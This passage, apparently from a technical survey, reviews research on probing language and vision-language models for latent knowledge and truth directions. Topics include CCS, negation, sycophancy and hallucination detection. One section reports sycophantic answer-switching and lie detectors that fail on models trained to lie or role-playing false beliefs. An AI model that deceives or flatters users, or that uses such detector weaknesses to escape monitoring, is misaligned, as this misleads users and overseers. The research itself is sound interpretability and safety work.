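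Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction. They told the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copied, then added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each prompt. The CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the hidden states did encode the right answer.

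Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may simply detect whether the answer repeats the word in Alice's opinion, so the result does not establish that CCS found a human simulator. The prompt also made her opinion unusually important, and an instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when she repeated her opinion several times.

In a subtler version, Alice identified the topics of short example texts. She answered correctly except on texts about companies, where she gave wrong answers on purpose because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer Alice would be expected to give, although she had not stated an opinion on those texts. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result in three other models.

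Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough of these consistent features for researchers to examine each one, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt it. Nobody has counted them, but the experiments show that researchers cannot assume the first consistent feature they find represents the truth.

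### Why simpler methods do about as well

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Burns and colleagues applied it to the difference between the two normalised hidden states in each pair, without the consistency and confidence loss terms that CCS uses. This method averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS.

Contrast-consistent search seems to work mainly because of the contrast pairs. Subtracting one text's hidden state from the other's removes much of what they share, such as the subject and style of a review. Normalising removes the average effect of the "Yes" or "No" ending. The largest remaining difference will often be whether the answer is right.

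The two methods also favour similar directions. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two hidden states along some direction, measured from their averages. Laurito and colleagues expand the quantity that PCA maximises as

variance of (X − Y) = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The squares are large when both states are far from the middle, which makes the probe confident. The last term increases the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent.

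Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, show that the verdict itself depends only on the difference between the two states. They also compared several methods on five datasets, using hidden states from three models:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 63.9 |
| CCS | 71.1 |
| PCA | 73.1 |
| Midpoint-displacement loss | 75.6 |
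| Labelled probe | 86.7 |

A random direction scores well above 50 percent, partly because the evaluation reverses the answers of any probe that is wrong more often than right. CCS improves on a random direction by less than a third as much as the probe trained with labels does.

Fry and colleagues introduced the midpoint-displacement loss, which rewards a large distance between the two states in a pair and penalises variation in their midpoint. One setting balances the two terms. The loss beat CCS by more than 4 points, but they used labels to choose the setting, so this is not yet a label-free improvement.

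They also advise against treating CCS outputs as probabilities. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more confident outputs than the one on its decoder, even though the encoder probe was right 52 percent of the time and the decoder probe 98 percent.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined the losses by removing one at a time. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points.

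| Dataset | CCS (%) | Confidence loss only (%) | Consistency loss only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The confidence loss alone does nearly as well, which is odd if it only excludes answers of 0.5. To test whether it does more, Schouten and Bloem prevented this trivial solution in other ways, and the consistency loss still did badly by itself. They conclude that the confidence loss steers the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. If the hidden states vary little along a direction, all outputs are close to 0.5 and therefore consistent, whatever the direction represents. The steering towards high variation also helps explain the "Banana" result, because inserting a conspicuous word creates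 a direction with a lot of variation.

### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues' remedy, cluster normalisation, changes the third step of CCS. They average the two hidden states in each pair, sort these averages into groups of similar ones, and normalise within each group. In the example above, the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts would form separate groups. Within the "Banana" group, the "positive" texts average 1.5 and the "negative" ones −1.5, so subtracting the averages leaves zero and removes the distraction. They tested this on Mistral-7B:

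| Prompt | Method | Ordinary normalisation (%) | Cluster normalisation (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Reviews with random words | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| General claims, plain prompt | CCS | 66 | 65 | 81 |
| General claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | CCS | 76 | 76 | 81 |

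Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the probe trained on labels was still far more accurate. Alice's opinion distracted the probes less here than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Few of the ordinary CCS probes learned to predict her opinion, though most did little better than chance on the reviews.

The last two rows test a different problem. Following Farquhar and colleagues, Laurito and colleagues introduced the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith, and CCS became 10 points more accurate. Cluster normalisation did not reduce the difference between prompts. Laurito and colleagues interpret this as a failure to separate the model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates. But accuracy was still 73 percent when the prompt left out the professor and kept the instructions to be careful and literal, so the character may matter less than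 the instructions. The labelled probe scored 81 percent with every prompt, so the information was apparently there each time, and the prompt changed how easily an unlabelled method could find it.

Cluster normalisation also assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues think this holds in practice but want more tests. A model could work out a review's sentiment before it reaches the word "positive" or "negative", and both texts in the pair would then encode it. If the clusters formed around sentiment, normalising would remove the signal the probe needs.

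Schouten and Bloem find several candidate directions instead of one. They look for directions along which a pair's two states nearly cancel when added, relative to how much the states vary. This is an eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve directly, without random starting points. Ordinary CCS can vary widely with its starting point. On one dataset of sentence pairs, its accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 percent, while their main method gave 82 percent.

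Each candidate direction has a number that indicates how strongly it contrasts the two texts. When one number is far above the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. On a set of questions about causes and effects, two directions stood out. The stronger one separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, such as guests being gracious from guests being hungry after a host serves dinner. The other gave the right answer 70 percent of the time, compared with a median of 55 percent for CCS. Schouten and Bloem recognised the sentiment direction by reading examples, but needed labels to tell that the other tracked the right answers.

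Another way to check a direction is to test whether its verdicts stay coherent when the statement itself changes. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, did this with pairs of harmful and safe claims in 16 models. One pair sets the claim that women are too emotional to lead against the claim that they are effective leaders in many fields. If p and q are the probe's outputs for agreeing with the two claims, their contradiction index is roughly

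pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Outputs of 0.92 and 0.14 give about 0.20, a clear separation. Outputs of 0.85 and 0.88 give 0.77, because the probe accepts both claims. For pairs that differ only by the word "not", Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse only in the models that had separated harmful from safe claims well, so the probe in those models was responding to more than the presence of an extra word. However, a probe that detects offensive claims rather than false ones could also pass these tests.

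For facts that people can check, a labelled probe still works better than CCS, even with these repairs. CCS would be most useful on questions that people cannot answer reliably, but it is also hardest to verify there, because researchers would have no labels with which to tell truth from a popular belief. It could still narrow the search to a few directions to test in other ways. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) extends the basic idea from yes-or-no questions to rankings.

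### Contrast pairs with pictures

Nobody seems to have published results for CCS on images. A repository by ducndh, *Toward Understanding Hallucinations through Latent Knowledge*, contains code for applying CCS to LLaVA-1.5-7B, using questions about which objects a picture contains, and to CLIP, which matches images with captions. The repository reports no results.

In a hypothetical example, a researcher could collect photographs of traffic lights and give a VLM each one twice, once with "Is the light red? Yes" and once with "Is the light red? No". The remaining steps would be the same as for text. If CCS gave the verdict "Yes" for a photograph of a red light that the VLM called green, that would suggest a reporting failure.

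In most VLMs, the visual tokens cannot adapt to the question, so they are identical in both halves of the pair and their difference is zero. CCS would therefore have to use the hidden state at the final "Yes" or "No". If the visual tokens encoded red but that information never reached the end of the text, CCS would miss it. To search the visual tokens, the researcher could instead pair each photograph with a copy in which the lamp has the other colour. A probe trained on these pairs could find the lamp's colour, but not whether a statement about it is true.

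The language prior could mislead a probe in the same way as Alice's opinion. For questions about many objects, such as "Is the banana yellow?", a probe could satisfy both losses by giving the answer expected from text alone. To detect this, a researcher would need to use pictures that contradict expectation in about half the cases, such as green bananas, and score the probe's answers against both the picture and the prior. With ordinary photographs, the two scores would be nearly the same.

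## Whether a single direction stands for truth

If a model represented truth in the same way for every subject, a probe trained on statements about cities would also work on statements about Spanish words. Such a model would meet the uniformity standard, which requires one decoding method to work across subjects. Some truth directions carry over surprisingly well to new subjects, but others fail on statements negated with "not".

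### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, find a direction by averaging. They take the mean hidden state of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The further a new hidden state lies along θ, the more likely the probe rates the statement to be true.

The weights of an ordinary linear probe also form a direction, but it can be a different one. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, truth adds (2, 0) to it, and an unrelated feature, such as a mention of a capital city, adds (3, 3).

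| Statement | Hidden state | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no capital | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| True, capital | (5, 3) | 10 | 2 |
| False, no capital | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| False, capital | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly what truth adds. However, scoring statements along this direction places the false statement about a capital above the true statement that is not about one. An ordinary probe would learn (1, −1), which cancels the effect of the capital and separates true statements from false ones perfectly. That direction is better for classifying, but adding it to a false statement's hidden state does not produce the hidden state of a true one. The difference of means is therefore the more natural choice for changing what the model does.

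Marks and Tegmark tested three LLaMA-2 models on simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the two larger models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers correctly classified over 95 percent of statements about Spanish words as true or false.

The truth probes had found more than how probable a text was. Marks and Tegmark trained another probe to separate likely from unlikely text that contained no facts, and it did worse than chance on some datasets where the true statements were improbable. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for plain statements about cities, but −0.63 with "not" added, because a model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "Paris is not in".

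They also tested whether the models used the direction. They asked a model to label Spanish translations as TRUE or FALSE, and added θ to the hidden states near the end of each false statement. If D is the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, the effect is

(D for altered false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones.

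| Training statements | Method | Effect, 13B model | Effect, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Ordinary probe | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Ordinary probe | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The last row weakens the case for a truth direction, because a direction that represents only how likely a text is worked almost as well. In the 70B model, it even beat the direction from plain statements about cities. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 on these translations, so pushing the model towards "probable" also pushed it towards "true". However, the likely-text direction did much worse at making true statements look false in the 70B model (0.27, against 0.95 for the direction from statements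 about cities with and without "not"). Repeating the test on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would better show whether truth or probability explains the results. Marks and Tegmark also accept that their simple statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that a truth direction helps a model predict text because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. After a sentence that puts Chicago in Canada, a model can predict the next sentence better if it represents the first as false. They trained a one-layer toy model on such text. It quickly memorised individual facts, and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction. If large models learn the direction in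 the same way, it may represent the reliability of the current text more than the model's own view.

### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained classifiers on statements without "not" and tested them on new subjects. The classifiers labelled 81 to 83 percent of plain scientific facts correctly, but only 37 to 41 percent of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain versions of these facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

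A score below 50 percent is more informative than a score at chance, because it means the classifiers tended to get negations backwards. This would happen if they detected whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together and ignored "doesn't". Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent a feature of this kind, which they call "close association".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Along the general direction, G, true statements are on the positive side whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity direction, P, true statements are on the positive side in plain sentences and on the negative side in negated ones. If both are equally strong, four statements about Paris might have these positions:

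| Statement | True? | G | P | G + P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained on only the first two statements cannot separate G from P, so it uses both and gives the two negated statements the same score. Training on all four makes P useless, so only G remains useful. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues trained on both kinds of statement correctly classified 94 percent of simple statements. It was right 95 percent of the time on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79 percent for an ordinary probe and 73 percent for CCS.

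### How the direction changes through the layers

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models, and they report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified other plain statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they gave almost every false negation a higher truth score than almost every true one. Probes trained the same way began to rank negations correctly in the middle layers.

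The changing strengths of G and P explain this reversal. At layer 7, P accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and G for about 10 percent. Variation grows with the square of strength, so P was roughly twice as strong. If P is doubled in the example, a probe trained on plain statements scores the true negation (1 × 1) + (2 × −2) = −3 and the false one 3, which is backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, G and P each accounted for about 33 percent. In later layers, G was stronger. If G is doubled instead, the true negation scores 3 and the false one −3.

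The two directions therefore seem to reflect a temporary stage in the model's processing. The model may first link Paris with France and apply the "not" afterwards. A researcher who probed only layer 7 would wrongly conclude that the model cannot handle negation.

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder. Some gave a count, such as that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. A probe trained on such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones. A probe trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on lists of five, probably because a model can check a list of two without counting. Similarly, probes worked well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but much less well on those with two or three.

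The researchers did not test whether the models could judge these statements themselves. A model of this size may not have worked out how many of the five cities are German by the time it reaches the full stop. In that case, the direction would be weak because the model lacks the information, and it would not show how the model represents what it does know. Poulis and colleagues reply that the 0.82 shows the model can do the task. The hidden states do at least contain much of the answer, so the drop to 0.57 is a real failure of transfer. Their harder statements are also longer, which may explain some of the decline.

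Starting the prompt with "Is the following correct?" made the directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to those found without that instruction. It also helped some probes transfer to other kinds of statements. At layer 25, the average AUROC on simple facts for probes trained on one-operation sums rose from 0.96 to 1.0.

### Other tasks and other wordings

In the experiments above, the model processed statements that someone else had written. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were right, using seven sets of questions on general knowledge, biology and mathematics. They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5. The two most similar directions, both from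 general-knowledge questions, scored above 0.7, and each probe also worked well on the other's questions.

"Orthogonal" is somewhat too strong. The hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so even 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. A better reason to doubt a universal direction is that a probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. No weighted sum of the six directions closed the gap, and neither did a more complex classifier made of 16 small networks.

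This matters when using such a probe on new kinds of questions. Azizian and colleagues aimed to have the probe accept less than 30 percent of wrong answers. Their most cautious method accepted 9 percent of them on average, but it also accepted only 24 percent of the correct answers.

A probe can fail on new text because it learned the wrong feature, or because the model represents the new text less clearly. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these possibilities by training new probes on altered statements. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements. Scores fell as the alterations made the text less probable. Translation also reduced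 scores sharply, though it hardly changed the text's probability.

Newly trained non-linear probes scored no lower on negated statements. This suggests that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from what their classifiers had learned, and that the model still represented the truth of negated statements.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself depends on wording. Their results fit this in one respect, because the altered wording evidently affected more than the final report. The probes' accuracy also fell, though more slowly than that of the model's own judgement, measured by the probabilities of "true" and "false". But some of the decline may come from damaged statements, since a misspelled name may be unrecognisable and machine translation can introduce mistakes.

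### Sycophantic lying and other exceptions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tries to reconcile these results. It proposes that a model has many truth directions at once, some that work for almost any subject, some for a few and some for only one. The researchers tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, with five types of truth:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
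| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | It was not wrong to tell the jury the correct information |

A probe trained on any one type of statement worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying.

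To create sycophantic cases, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions. They then asked each question again with a short biography of an expert user who had already chosen an answer. In the sycophantic cases, the model switched from its first answer to the user's. In the comparison cases, the user's choice matched the model's first answer. The model agreed with the user in both, so a probe could not tell the cases apart by detecting agreement.

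The hidden states distinguished the two cases, since a probe trained on sycophantic lying scored above 0.95. It is less certain that the model was lying. Someone unsure about a physics question has good reason to defer to a physics professor. The model switched its answer in only 8.5 percent of cases, and less often when it was confident. The researchers got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Still, an expert's opinion can persuade someone to abandon a correct answer. If that happened here, a truth probe should not flag the new answer, because the model had come to accept it.

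The probes also scored about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers counted true statements as lies in this test, because the user expected false ones. The score fits neither a probe for literal truth, which should score close to 0, nor a probe for meeting the user's expectations, which should score close to 1.

Role-play causes similar problems for probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight probes from earlier work, and many failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

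In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to lie, after using the models' written reasoning to check what they believed. Detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. An AI judge that examined the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though it had an advantage because Cooney had also used written reasoning to check the models' beliefs.

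### One probe for every kind of truth

The spectrum study then trained a single probe on all the domains together, including sycophantic lying, and the probe did well on every one. The study concludes that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to isolate it, much as training on plain sentences fails to separate G from P.

A probe that works across several domains could also be adding up separate directions, one for each domain, since the hidden states have 8,192 numbers and leave plenty of room for them. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes. The spectrum study raises this possibility too. A general direction should also work on a domain left out of training, and Azizian and colleagues' probes did badly on that test. So the success of one set of weights across many subjects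 doesn't establish that the model represents truth in the same way for all of them.

Narrower directions also exist. The researchers removed the most general directions from the hidden states and trained new probes on what remained. Each new probe was accurate in its own domain and close to chance in the others.

To predict which probes would transfer, they compared directions with a cosine weighted by covariance, which describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together:

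similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance of the test data. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Now suppose the two numbers in the hidden states vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The weighted similarity is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes would classify most statements alike, because the second number, which they give opposite weights, hardly changes.

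This measure accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. A close fit is expected, because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes comes from the test domain and is almost always right, so any probe that agrees with it must also do well. The measure therefore nearly restates the transfer results, but it shows that ordinary cosines, including those that Azizian and colleagues report, can greatly understate how much two probes agree.

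Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, seems to move sycophantic lying further from other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the five types, without ethical truth, reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base Llama models, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is only correlational, and in the Qwen models the change appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

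### A direction that does not steer answers

The spectrum study also tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. The researchers added each one to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer of the same kind)

Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general ones lowered it by 0.07.

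A direction might classify statements as true or false in every domain without pushing the model's answers towards the truth. If we judge a direction by whether the model uses it, such a direction is weak evidence that the model believes anything, because the model may not rely on it when it answers.

This result is not strong evidence against belief either. The general direction includes variation related to sycophancy, and the sycophancy direction alone lowered the difference even more. The intervention also adds the same vector whichever answer the researchers are scoring, and marking everything as "true" gives the model no obvious reason to prefer the correct answer. Marks and Tegmark's test had a clearer prediction because their model labelled a finished statement. A model could use a truth direction to judge statements without using it to produce answers.

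The domain-specific directions did not do much better. A rise of 0.05 increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5 percent, and there was almost no effect on questions where the model had favoured the wrong answer. (Steering as a remedy for factual errors is a separate matter.)

### Objects that are not in the picture

Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *TruthPrInt*, looked for a similar signal in VLMs. They had three models describe photographs and labelled each object word as hallucinated if the object was missing from a reference description. They then trained a small neural network on the hidden state just before each object word, to predict hallucinations before the model wrote them.

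Some of the labels are probably wrong, because a reference description seldom lists everything in a photograph. A VLM that correctly mentions a small vase would count as hallucinating if the description left it out.

The detector was not very accurate overall, but it could work with very few false alarms. Duan and colleagues measure this with the positive likelihood ratio:

LR+ = share of hallucinated words flagged / share of real words flagged

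With a cut-off that flagged 1 percent of real objects, the ratio was close to 20, so the detector flagged about 20 percent of hallucinated ones. About 10 percent of the object words in MiniGPT-4's descriptions were hallucinated. For 1,000 object words, that would give:

| | Hallucinated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 9 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 891 |

The detector's flags are correct 69 percent of the time (20 of 29). A flag raises the odds that a word is hallucinated from 1:9 to 20:9, a ratio of 20. But the detector misses 80 of the 100 hallucinated words, and about 8 percent of the words it passes are still wrong, only slightly below the original 10 percent. The ratio alone isn't enough to tell how many errors a detector catches, because one that flagged 2 percent of hallucinated words and 0.1 percent of real ones would also have a ratio of 20.

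A detector trained on one vision-language model did poorly on another until Duan and colleagues aligned the two models' hidden states. For each model, they found the 64 directions along which its hidden states varied most. They measured how much each direction in one set overlapped with each direction in the other, and used these overlaps to align the two sets. A detector trained on MiniGPT-4 then kept its low false-alarm rate on LLaVA-1.5 and on a new set of photographs.

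Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that VLMs share "generic truthful directions". But they found a shared 64-dimensional subspace, and the network that classifies states within it need not use a single direction. The three VLMs in this test also build on language models from the Llama family, which may be why their hidden states are similar.

The detector is useful for correcting descriptions. When it flags a word, the method goes back to the earlier word in the sentence that the model was least confident about, tries the next most likely one and continues from there. If several attempts fail, it replaces the object word itself. In LLaVA-1.5, this reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 19.6 to 10.3 percent. That is more than one would expect from catching a fifth of the errors, probably because the default cut-off flags more words. However, stricter checking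 also makes the descriptions mention fewer objects.

As with probes for text, a correct warning does not mean that the VLM encoded what was really there.

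## Whether the visual evidence is present when the answer is wrong

To find out whether a VLM had the right answer available when it gave a wrong one, researchers try to read that answer from the VLM's vectors. On many tasks, their methods produce the right answer far more often than the VLM does, but they usually have some help that the VLM lacks.

### A VLM against its own vision encoder

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with the vision encoders inside them. Each VLM joined one of four encoders to the language model Vicuna. Training changed only the connector, so the encoder was identical inside and outside the VLM.

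Fu and colleagues chose six tasks that require good eyesight but little knowledge. In low-level matching, the VLM gets two photographs of the same scene, taken from different viewpoints or in different light. A dot marks a point in one photograph, and the VLM must pick which of four lettered dots in the other marks the same point. To test the encoder alone, they took its vectors for the patches under the five dots and chose the lettered dot whose vector was most similar to the reference dot's. This readout needs no training. Only the depth task required an extra network, which they trained to estimate distances.

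The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four encoders.

| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching: the same point in two views | 25 | 68 | 22 | 24 |
| Semantic correspondence: the same part of two animals or cars | 25 | 43 | 28 | 31 |
| Object affordance: parts with the same use, such as handles | 25 | 33 | 16 | 16 |
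| Depth: which of two objects is closer | 50 | 86 | 64 | 61 |
| Art style: which of two pictures matches a third | 50 | 73 | 51 | 44 |
| 3D objects: the odd one out of three or four images | 25–33 | 54 | 32 | 31 |

On every task except art style, the VLMs did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, gave the best readout on five of the six tasks but did not produce the best VLM on any. On low-level matching, it scored 82 percent alone and 17 percent inside a VLM.

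The comparison favours the encoder, because the readout starts with the positions of the five dots and a rule for comparing them. The VLM has to find the dots, read the letters and work out that it should compare what lies underneath. The encoder's vectors contain the information needed to work out the answer, "C", but they encode it in a weaker sense than they encode the colour of a red lamp, because no vector represents "C" itself. The VLM may never have learned the comparison that would produce it.

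### Three explanations for the drop

Wrong answers don't seem to arise mainly because the connector or the language model's layers destroy the visual information. Fu and colleagues repeated the readout at each stage of the VLM and found that accuracy mostly held up. The main exceptions were in the last layer, where DINOv2's vectors suddenly became much less useful for affordance and art style. The researchers suggest that this layer prioritizes producing words.

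Another possible explanation for the wrong answers is that the VLM misunderstands the question. The researchers tested this by placing 1, 5 or 10 trainable vectors in front of the prompt and training them on 1,000 examples of the task, which amounts to searching for the best possible opening words. Accuracy rose only slightly.

The remaining possible cause was the language model's ability to use what it receives. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks, though it did little for the 3D objects. It also increased attention to the dots and letters, and reduced the VLM's bias towards certain letters. For semantic correspondence, they measured the mismatch between how often the VLM chose each letter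 and how often that letter was correct, where 0 means no mismatch. Fine-tuning the language model reduced the mismatch from 0.34 to 0.08, but it was 0.39 after fine-tuning either of the other parts.

This is good evidence about where a change helps, which is how Fu and colleagues present it, but weaker evidence that the language model already had the answer. The error could have come from a missing skill, because five thousand worked examples could teach the model to compare two points for the first time. *DepthLM* supports the view that VLMs can learn such skills. It reports that, after fine-tuning on text answers, they can match specialised vision models at estimating distances without changes to their architecture.

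Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose that VLMs lack this skill because training teaches them to turn visual information into text, so they can reason only about things that correspond to concepts the language model already has. A spot halfway along a zebra's flank, for example, has no name. If this is right, VLMs should do much better on details that do have names, such as colours.

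### Reading a colour from the visual tokens

Veikherman and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 crowded photographs, then looked for the right answer in the visual tokens.

The VELens method builds on the logit lens. A language model's output step is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the last-layer hidden state gives every vocabulary token a score. Hidden states in earlier layers have the same length, so a researcher can multiply W by any of them and see which words score highest. In LLaVA, the highest-scoring words for the visual tokens over a white plate were meaningless in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. For the tokens over a hat and a bowl, the right noun appeared almost from the first layer.

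The top word is often useless, as Krojer and colleagues found. VELens therefore ignores the top word and asks whether the right answer ranks above its rivals:

score = competing tokens ranked below the right answer / all competing tokens

Suppose the right answer is "red". The questions allow 11 colours, and each has four forms (capitalised or not, with or without a leading space), so the other ten colours give 40 competing tokens. If the highest-ranked form of "red" is only 900th in the vocabulary but ranks above 36 of those 40, the score is 0.9. A method based on probabilities would miss this, since the 900th token has almost no probability. For colours in LLaVA, the best probability-based probe had an AUROC of 0.79, while VELens reached 0.97.

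To build the attribute probe, Veikherman and colleagues average the scores of all visual tokens inside a box around the object, which gives one number per layer. A logistic regression trained on labelled photographs then combines these numbers to predict whether the object has an attribute, such as being red. In the most accurate version, each colour, material and shape has its own probe.

The object probe checks whether the VLM represents the traffic light itself in that part of the image. One version ranks the object's name against the whole vocabulary and is trained to distinguish the area inside the box from the area outside. It had an AUROC of 0.90 for LLaVA and 0.81 for Qwen. A version based on attention from the object's name in the question did better, with 1.00 and 0.96. Combining this attention-based object probe with the rank-based attribute probe gave an overall AUROC of 0.95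 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

The information appeared at different depths. In Qwen, evidence about material was already strong in the early layers, while evidence about colour rose sharply near the final layer. A researcher who examined only one fixed layer could therefore wrongly conclude that Qwen lacked evidence about a colour.

### From 84.4 to 77.5 percent

An error counts as a reporting failure if both probes find their evidence. By this test, reporting failures made up 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's. But the probes make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derive a lower bound on these shares.

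Let μ be the true share of reporting failures, and n the share of errors in which the probes find nothing. For LLaVA, n is 15.6 percent. Some of those errors may be cases where the evidence was there and the probes missed it. The rest are cases where the evidence was absent, which make up 1 − μ of all errors, and the probes correctly found nothing in some proportion r of them. So n must be at least r(1 − μ), and rearranging gives

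μ ≥ 1 − n / r

Nobody can measure r directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues instead add noise to the object until it is visibly damaged but still recognisable, and measure how often the probes then find nothing. They assume that the probes would find nothing at least as often if the evidence were absent. This seems reasonable at first, since a damaged lamp still shows some red.

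Their published bound implies that the probes found nothing in about 69.3 percent of LLaVA's errors after the damage. The calculation is then

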